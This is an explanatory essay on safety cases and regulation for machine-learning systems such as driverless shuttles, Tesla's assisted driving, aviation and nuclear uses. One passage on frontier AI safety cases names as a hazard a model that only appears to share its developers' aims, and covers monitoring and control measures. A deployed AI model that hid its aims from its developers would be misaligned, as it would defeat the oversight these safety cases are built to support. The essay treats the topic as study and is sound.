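People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they can easily overlook weak assumptions. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to write the argument. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if the claims under it are true. For example, engineers might argue that a shuttle is safe because they have controlled hazards A, B and C. That step isn't deductive, because there may be a hazard D. To make it deductive, they have to add the claim that the list of hazards is complete and find evidence for it, which gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

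The engineers must also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Some defeaters weaken the evidence, as when the team tested last year's software. Others contradict the claim, such as a log of the detector missing a man in a dark coat. The engineers can show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the case to remove it. If some doubt remains, they have to record it and decide openly whether to accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe.

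Evidence has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of how well it does so compares *a*, the chance of getting the evidence if the claim is true, with *b*, the chance of getting it if the claim is false:

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

Values of the measure near 1 mean strong support, and values near 0 mean almost none. Suppose the detector passes 3,000 staged encounters without a miss. If it misses one person in 10,000, the chance of this result is 74%. If it misses one in 1,000, the chance is 5%, so the measure is 0.87 and the test separates the two possibilities well. But a detector that misses two in 10,000 would pass 55% of the time. The measure is then only 0.15, even though such a detector breaks the requirement.

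### Putting a number on the argument

A single figure that combines such judgements for the whole case depends mostly on how the claims are related, which is usually what the engineers know least about. Suppose the shuttle's case rests on 20 claims, all of which have to be true, and the engineers are 95% sure of each. The chance that all 20 are true is 36% if the claims are independent and 95% if they are true or false together, and it could be zero if the errors never overlap.

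Another approach counts defeaters. A case with 20 identified defeaters, 19 of them resolved, scores 19|20 (*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 2024). The score is the same whether the remaining defeater is a missing signature or a faulty backup brake. The engineers could also raise it to 39|40 by identifying and resolving 20 more easy defeaters.

Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods for quantifying confidence in safety cases for NASA in 2017. They found that the methods could give implausible results and that their proponents had rarely tested them experimentally. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* objects that the methods need reliable confidence values as inputs, but these values are themselves subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against numerical scores in most cases and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high.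 *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also cites their argument that no single measurement can capture confidence.

Numbers can still help find the weak point in an argument, even if no one believes the final figure. In Strigini's example from earlier, a 10% doubt about a safety analysis outweighed the analysis itself, and a rating of "high" would have hidden that. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying a range of values to see which ones change the conclusion.

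### Testing the case in service

Some assumptions can only be checked after the shuttles start running. Philip Koopman recommends checking them with safety performance indicators, which UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, also uses. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

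Deaths are a poor test of the shuttles' safety claim, because even if the shuttles were ten times as dangerous as it allows, the whole fleet would have only about a 1 in 57 chance of killing someone in two years. The town would learn more by counting how often the backup brake stops for a person the detector missed. If the figures above are right, this should happen about once in a million hours. The fleet runs for about 7,200 hours in its first month, so the chance of even one such event in that month is less than 1%, and a single one would be good reason to reopen the safety case.

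Other indicators can test the operational profile. Suppose the case assumes that 5% of encounters with pedestrians happen on rainy nights, and the shuttles have 2,000 encounters a week. A normal week would have about 80 to 120 of these rainy-night encounters. If the share doubled, there would be about 200, and the town would notice within a week.

An indicator helps only if it measures the right thing. Federal regulators learned of Waymo's school-bus defect from a media report. Counting how often cars moved off while a bus had its stop arm out could have revealed the defect sooner, if the cars had recorded the arm correctly.

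### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The year before, BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence and its adviser QinetiQ.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the work as finished although it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case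 would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

He therefore wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and proposed shorter documents called "risk cases" that focused on the main dangers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

One disaster shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not how often safety cases fail or how many accidents they prevent. Comparing an industry before and after it adopts safety cases doesn't isolate their effect. Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but the disaster prompted other changes too. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, warn against giving safety cases all the credit for better practice, because companies also began to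 manage risks more actively and developed stronger safety cultures. In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, looked for evidence that safety cases work and found mostly opinion and advice on how to write them.

It should be easier to test whether reviewers notice bad arguments. In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues examined real safety arguments and compiled a taxonomy of the fallacies they found. Their study shows that flaws get into finished cases, but not what share of flaws a typical reviewer catches. Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find.

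SMIRK's published case seems to contain a flaw of this kind. One requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one image. The researchers judged the results against a lower threshold of 97%. With the out-of-distribution check running, 97.7% of sequences passed in the final tests, which meets the lower threshold but not the original one. Engineers had formally inspected the requirements, and the researchers relied on the paper's peer review to check the finished case.

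SMIRK's inspectors also used a technique for estimating how many flaws remain. Suppose two reviewers work separately, and one finds 12 flaws and the other 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first finds about 60% of all flaws. If so, there are 20 flaws in total, and the reviewers have found 16 of them. The estimate of four remaining flaws is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, as people from the same company might.

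### Guarding the component or assuring it

Safety engineers disagree about how much of a safety case should rest on the learned component. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge developers to "start engineering systems that Use AI Safely" instead of trying to make AI models safe. Their main reason is that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that dangerous systems need, and nobody understands a trained network well enough to supply the missing evidence. They would base the safety case on simple safeguards, which engineers can understand completely.

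*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes how this could work in a plant that already has an independent shutdown system. The owner adds an AI controller and a monitor in a Simplex arrangement, with the old controller as the fallback. For the safety argument, the owner only has to show that neither addition can interfere with the shutdown system. The AI can keep learning while it runs the plant.

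This works well when a simple device can recognize danger and bring the system to a safe state, which is harder in traffic. For cars, Winther and Fredriksen suggest following a cable in the road to keep to the lane, and using lidar or radar with simple rules to avoid collisions. Few roads have such a cable. Winther and Fredriksen also treat needless interventions as a problem of reliability, not safety, but needless stops in traffic can be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that safeguards in traffic often need AI to perceive their surroundings.

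Engineers who want to assure the component itself, as AMLAS does, can reply that some component has to detect pedestrians, and that the safety case needs evidence about that component. The shuttle's backup brake makes the detector's target a hundred times easier to meet, but the detector still has to meet it. Careful work on the data can also reveal, before anyone is hurt, that it contains no photographs of people on crutches.

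Good development practice doesn't establish a system's failure rate. SMIRK's researchers completed every AMLAS document for a detector that was allowed to miss 7% of cases. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, which focuses on components, acknowledges that engineers still debate whether a convincing safety case is possible for a function as complex as detecting obstacles by camera. It points to a convincing case for a much simpler learned function, whose developers could determine the relevant properties of the model and its surroundings with high certainty.

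Adding a backup to the shuttle cuts the failure-free encounters needed to test the detector from 3 million to 30,000. But the town must also show that the backup catches 99% of the people the detector misses, which takes 300 failure-free tests on such people. If the detector misses one person in 10,000, finding 300 of them takes 3 million encounters, as many as testing the detector without a backup. The backup therefore reduces testing only if the town can produce realistic misses on purpose or has a separate argument that the backup works for everyone, such as the geometric guarantee for lidar described earlier.

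### General-purpose models

The shuttle has one task and one route, but a general-purpose model such as a large language model has no settled operating envelope, because its users keep finding new uses for it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a correct answer is often hard to specify. A model can also cause harm by doing exactly what the user wants, such as helping someone make a weapon.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gives further reasons why traditional safety cases don't fit AI systems. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may be no agreed right answers to test against. A supplier may also change a model without notifying the companies that have built products on it.

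One paper proposes reusable templates for safety cases. The templates sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, and show how to combine them for four recurring problems: abilities that emerge during testing, comparisons without known right answers, updates after release, and decisions based on a risk threshold. The paper applies the templates to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

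In that example, comparing the AI with a panel of officials is useful but limited. If they agree on 90% of bids, nobody knows which is right about the other 10%, or whether both are wrong about some of the 90%. The government can claim at most that the AI is no worse than the panel, which had no safety case itself. The system does have a definite use, so its owner can describe an operating envelope even though the model's developer can't.

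The developer doesn't need an envelope if it can argue that the model can't cause a particular harm. If the model can't help with a serious cyberattack whatever the user asks, the mix of requests doesn't matter. Evidence for this usually comes from testers who tried to get such help and failed. The claim no longer holds if somebody later succeeds with a better prompt or further training.

Goemans and colleagues published a template that applies this kind of argument to cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the template using Assurance 2.0. One claim in the template is that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day. The template includes a defeater against the evidence for this claim but doesn't specify whether the developer should resolve it or accept it as a remaining risk.

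Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, concentrate on the moment of release and treat a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong in tests. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A case written only at the end could become "paper safety", a formality that confirms a decision already made.

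Their alternative starts with a list of hazards before training and continues until the developer retires the model. For each hazard, the developer first tries to eliminate it, then reduces the risk and records what remains. The two hazards in their worked example are a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. The argument for each includes controls during development, at release and afterwards. The controls for the weapons hazard include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and monitoring its outputs.

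Early controls of this kind could prevent some dangerous abilities from developing, but they can't cover an ability nobody expected. A developer would therefore still need something like Lee and colleagues' templates for revising the case when tests reveal an unexpected ability. The worked example is also only an outline, with "X%" in place of test results. Even with real figures, someone would have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues assign that decision to those affected, including regulators, users and developers.

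## What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators have long decided how much remaining risk is acceptable in cars, aircraft and nuclear plants, and several are now adapting their rules to systems that use machine learning. Under most of the new rules, the manufacturer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, argues that it is safe in those conditions, and keeps collecting evidence after approval. Regulators often leave open how strong the evidence has to be.

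### Driverless vehicles

The EU's 2022 rules cover driverless vehicles that work in a predefined area, run between fixed points on a predefined route, or park themselves. The town's shuttles would qualify. The European Commission considers automated driving too complex to assess by tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" in the relevant traffic scenarios throughout its life. The rules' limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour isn't binding, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

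The rules capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type of vehicle. In March 2026, the European Commission decided to lift the cap only for valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) made the matching change to the rules for whole vehicles.

A self-parking car may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path. In one test, the car has to stop for the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The tester places the object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. If the car stopped once in each of the eight positions, the calculation behind the 3/*p* rule would rule out only failure rates above 31%, even if the positions were a random sample of what happens in car parks. The tests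 can therefore expose a bad system, but most of the evidence that the car avoids every collision has to come from the manufacturer's documents.

The manufacturer also specifies the size of the smallest relevant object. A crawling toddler is covered only if that object is no larger than the toddler. The approval authority sets the pass mark and can ask for more scenarios, so whether a toddler is tested can depend largely on whether its staff think to include one.

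According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the global rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 are now UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explains how to apply the rules to ordinary driving, critical situations and failures. It also covers how a manufacturer shows that its simulations are credible.

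Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the government has published in draft. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. China plans to bring in its own requirements in July 2027. In Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), the engineer Li Jun describes a move away from checklists. Manufacturers will have to explain why a system is safe within its operating envelope, what data and assumptions the argument depends on, and what risk remains.

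| | Operating envelope | Testing | Change after approval | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules of 2022, in force | Predefined areas, routes or car parks, within limits that the manufacturer describes | Traffic scenarios, plus a review of the manufacturer's safety management and simulations | The manufacturer reports changes, and the authority decides whether to test again | The manufacturer collects data and reports to the authority |
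| UN Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026 | The manufacturer describes it | Track, road and simulated tests, supported by a safety case | The manufacturer's safety management has to cover changes | The manufacturer monitors and reports |
| Great Britain, draft of 2026 | The vehicle must stay within defined limits | The principles cover hazards, vehicle control and vulnerable road users, but the industry wants metrics | The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization | The government must monitor how authorized vehicles perform |
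| China, planned for July 2027 | The manufacturer must explain why the system is safe inside it | A safety argument with supporting data | The manufacturer stays responsible for the vehicle's whole life | The manufacturer has a legal duty to monitor and report |

### The public road as a laboratory

None of these rules can establish before approval whether a vehicle meets a limit as strict as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the EU's rules aren't meant to. They restrict where the vehicle may drive, test its overall behaviour without examining how its components work, and move much of the checking to public roads and to the period after sale. Testing and deployment then merge, and the public become subjects in an experiment that never formally ends. Regulators keep adjusting the rules and the technology in response to what happens.

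Eriksson is right that uncertainty remains at approval, since a manufacturer would need 3 × 10⁷ hours without a death to support the EU's indicative limit. But regulators can limit the resulting harm by capping the number of vehicles. Suppose a manufacturer registers 1,500 vehicles a year at a steady rate, and each runs 12 hours a day. If they are ten times as dangerous as the limit allows, the first death should come after about seven months, when about 830 vehicles are on the road. If the authority takes a month to investigate and stop them, they will cause about 0.3 more deaths on average. An uncapped fleet of 100,000 such vehicles would probably kill someone within a day or two and cause about 36 more deaths during a month's investigation.

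The main case for staged approval is that capping the fleet gives time to notice a problem and act on it. The capped fleet takes about three years to accumulate 3 × 10⁷ hours, and the uncapped one takes 25 days. The cap doesn't reduce the expected number of deaths over those hours, which is the same however many vehicles share them.

That benefit depends on a good reason for moving to the next stage. When the European Commission lifted the cap for valet parking, it cited progress in the technology and new UN rules on steering and braking, but no number of hours driven without a serious failure. Low speeds in car parks may justify this, but the same reasons would only weakly support lifting the cap on shuttles. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, expects the EU's future rules for unlimited numbers of driverless vehicles to cover only specific uses in limited environments.

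### Tesla's Dutch approval

A dispute in 2026 tested how far one country's approval can support use in others. On 10 April, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel while the software drives, but they must watch the road and remain responsible. RDW says it examined the system for more than 18 months on a test track and public roads, and that using it correctly contributes positively to road safety.

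RDW relied on an exception for new technology. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that the applicant must show at least the same level of safety as the current requirements provide. Other EU countries may recognize such an approval before the whole EU votes on it.

The parties compared the system with different baselines. Tesla used the average American driver. Traficom asked whether drivers could control the car as well as they can with the assistance systems already on the market. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) compared it with the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires, and cited independent research that found no evidence of further safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving. A car could do better than the average American driver and still fail the other two comparisons.

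Tesla's own comparison also had flaws. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla told Swedish regulators its system drove more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. The figure counted only Tesla crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, but included much milder crashes for human drivers. It also compared Teslas with cars much older on average. Waymo's comparison, described earlier, counts the same kind of crash for its cars and for human drivers.

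Even a sound American figure would have been weak evidence, because RDW says the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. RDW says it doesn't base decisions on marketing claims or outside statistics, and that it checked the data Tesla collected during the tests. It didn't tell Reuters what those data measured. According to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026), Tesla asked to keep the safety file behind the approval sealed, which would prevent outside researchers from checking it.

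Tesla's European test driving covered too little distance to establish a death rate. The company reported 1.6 million test kilometres, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. If nobody died over that distance, the 3/*p* rule gives an upper limit of about 1.9 deaths per million kilometres. That limit is 375 times the human rate, assuming that human drivers cause five deaths per billion kilometres. The approval must therefore depend mainly on tests of particular behaviour and on the driver's ability to correct mistakes.

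A driver's ability to take over can vary with the road, so Finland's regulator, Traficom, examined the question again. It looked at whether a driver could take over after the system made a sudden mistake on a slippery road at higher speeds. The driver first has to move both hands to the steering wheel, which the system may be turning at that moment. Traficom also considered overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the cameras' view, since Tesla's manual warns that the system may perform less well on sharply curving roads. It also checked whether the approval had allowed for wear, because Tesla's maintenance programme has no regular condition inspections.

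Traficom nevertheless viewed the system positively overall, saying that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver and had coped with difficult weather in other markets. Prior (2026) reports that Finland, Italy and nine other countries had recognized the approval by late November. In June, ETSC (2026) noted that the Danish motoring association FDM had reported a serious error in the system's behaviour, but Denmark recognized the approval too.

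The first version of the approved system let drivers set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. Tesla argued that the car might otherwise drive too slowly when it misread a limit, or hold up faster traffic. Traficom pointed out that the setting also allowed deliberate speeding, which is common in Finland. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved a 10% margin in November, which would allow 88 km/h on the same road. Four countries had accepted the Dutch approval by mid-June, when the margin was still 50%. The review by other countries therefore led to a safer setting, but drivers had already been using the earlier one for months.

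France, which had objected to the speeding and the driver monitoring, now plans to vote for EU-wide approval on 15 December. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) says that Tesla has tightened its driver monitoring and that France has asked for closer monitoring of the system's performance on French roads. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the national approvals.

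ETSC asked countries to wait for meaningful evidence from Dutch roads. Counting deaths would provide that evidence very slowly. Finland has about 6,500 cars that could use the system. If each drove 15,000 kilometres a year with it switched on, they would need more than six years without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the one assumed for human drivers. Milder events, such as late takeovers or crossed lane markings, are common enough to count within months, but someone has to record and investigate them. ETSC notes that Europe has no independent body like the American agencies that investigated Waymo's school-bus violations.

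The Dutch tests can support claims in other countries about things that don't vary by country, such as whether the car detects that the driver has looked away. They provide much less support for claims that depend on ice, blind bends or local driving habits. The earlier calculation for moving a driverless car to a second city showed that even modest doubt about such differences quickly increases the evidence needed.

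### Aircraft

Aviation regulators set numerical safety targets for aircraft, such as no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. For conventional software, they usually ask developers to follow a development process rather than demonstrate a failure rate. The process is stricter when an error could do more harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is extending this approach to machine learning under the name learning assurance. It published detailed guidance in 2024 and proposed formal specifications in November 2025.

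Conventional assurance traces each requirement to the code that implements it. A trained network has no lines of code that correspond to "recognize a runway in rain", so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) looks for assurance in the data and the training. Developers have to define the learned component's operating envelope and show that their data are complete and representative of it. They keep the test data separate from the training data and estimate how much worse the model might perform on new inputs than it did in testing. In operation, a monitor should detect when inputs fall outside the envelope.

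EASA's 2024 guidance covers models that finish learning before they enter service. If an airline wanted a runway detector to recognize a new type of lighting, the developer would have to retrain it, repeat the affected assurance work and seek approval for the change. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE, describes this kind of development process in more detail, but it was still a draft at the end of 2025.

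A careful process can prevent many errors, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, as SMIRK's 34 documents showed. Aviation regulators have accepted conventional software without one because they can inspect the code and have decades of experience with the process. They have neither advantage with neural networks, so EASA has to rely more on its estimate of performance on new inputs. That estimate holds only if the new inputs come from the same conditions as the test data.

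### Nuclear plants

In its principles, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also sets figures for the risk from a whole site. The basic limit on any nearby resident's risk of being killed by an accident there is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the objective is 1 in a million. The operator must also reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, and makes its argument in a safety case.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, considers how learned systems could fit into this approach. It advises ONR but doesn't change its rules. Adelard identifies two obstacles to ordinary assurance. Developers often can't specify exactly what a model should do, and its opaque reasoning makes it hard to predict what could go wrong. Testing can't make up for this, because without a full specification, testers can't be sure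 which results are correct or which cases are missing.

Adelard therefore recommends starting with the whole system, including its safeguards and operators, before analysing the AI component. Suppose a model examines images of welds for cracks. If inspectors still examine every image, a crack the model misses does little harm unless they have begun to trust the model and look less carefully. If they examine only the images that the model flags, the same miss could leave a crack in a pipe. The operating envelope and the test score are the same in both cases, but the second arrangement needs much stronger evidence about the model.

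The safety argument then depends partly on the inspectors, and Adelard wants designs that help people recognize when an AI system is going wrong. An operator who sees only correct answers gets little practice at this.

Adelard also advises against relying on models that keep learning in operation. An assessor would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Like EASA's guidance, its analysis assumes that models stop learning before deployment.

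Bloomfield and Rushby make a very similar case for basing safety on the whole system, but it isn't independent support because Bloomfield co-founded Adelard.

### General EU law

The EU's AI Act sets requirements across industries for high-risk AI systems, such as many medical devices. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. If the system continues to learn in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs.

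The Act doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate, and although providers must state their system's accuracy, they have a lot of choice in which figure to report. For example, the sepsis model that Kamran and colleagues tested had a high AUC only when they included scores from after doctors had begun to act. A provider could truthfully report that AUC, but a hospital that wanted early warnings would learn almost nothing from it. Standards for each kind of system could specify which figure to report.

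The Act also requires providers to plan how they will monitor their systems after sale. Providers can make later changes without a new assessment if they described those changes in the original one, much like under the FDA's predetermined change control plans. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already need a safety assessment. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

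Most of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, don't apply directly to road vehicles or aircraft. The European Commission has to take them into account when it writes rules for those products, so the shuttle's developers would face them only through vehicle law.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, applies from 20 January 2027 and is stricter about learning in use. If a safety function has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer can't certify it without an assessment by an outside body. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety function in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. The machine must also be able to record data on its safety decisions,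 which the manufacturer keeps for a year.

A hypothetical factory robot arm might learn to slow down when a worker approaches. If it learned from many uneventful days that it could slow down later, it might eventually hit someone. The manufacturer could set a minimum distance that learning cannot reduce, and show that this distance is safe without predicting everything the arm might learn. This is the same idea as using a simple monitor to guard a complex controller, and it works only if the arm's sensors reliably locate the worker.

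### What counts as safe enough

Most of these regulators are wary of systems that change by themselves. EASA and Adelard assume that the model is fixed, and the machinery rules allow learning only within fixed limits. With a fixed model, developers can tell which version the evidence describes, but the model can't adapt if a new school opens on the shuttle's route. The developers then have to retrain it and decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

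Regulators agree much less on a safety target. Under British law, driverless vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, but as noted earlier, nobody can calculate a crash rate for the remaining drivers. If their rate were half the average, a manufacturer would need twice as many failure-free miles to show that its vehicles matched it, and five times as many if the rate were a fifth of the average.

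Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a single number, such as a maximum death rate, as the legal standard. A limit on deaths does not cover injuries or blocked ambulances, and a manufacturer can meet it on paper by choosing favourable assumptions. A number that suits a shuttle at 30 km/h may be wrong for a lorry on a motorway. Regulators also have to act on evidence such as a car driving past a stopped school bus, because a death rate would show the danger too late.

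Without a numerical risk limit, however, two authorities can examine the same file and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. The approval authority would use a measure proposed by the manufacturer to judge whether the shuttle's remaining risk is reasonable. Aviation and nuclear regulators avoid part of this problem by setting targets for the whole aircraft or site and letting engineers divide them among components. A town could likewise publish a limit for its shuttle service before it sees any manufacturer's evidence.
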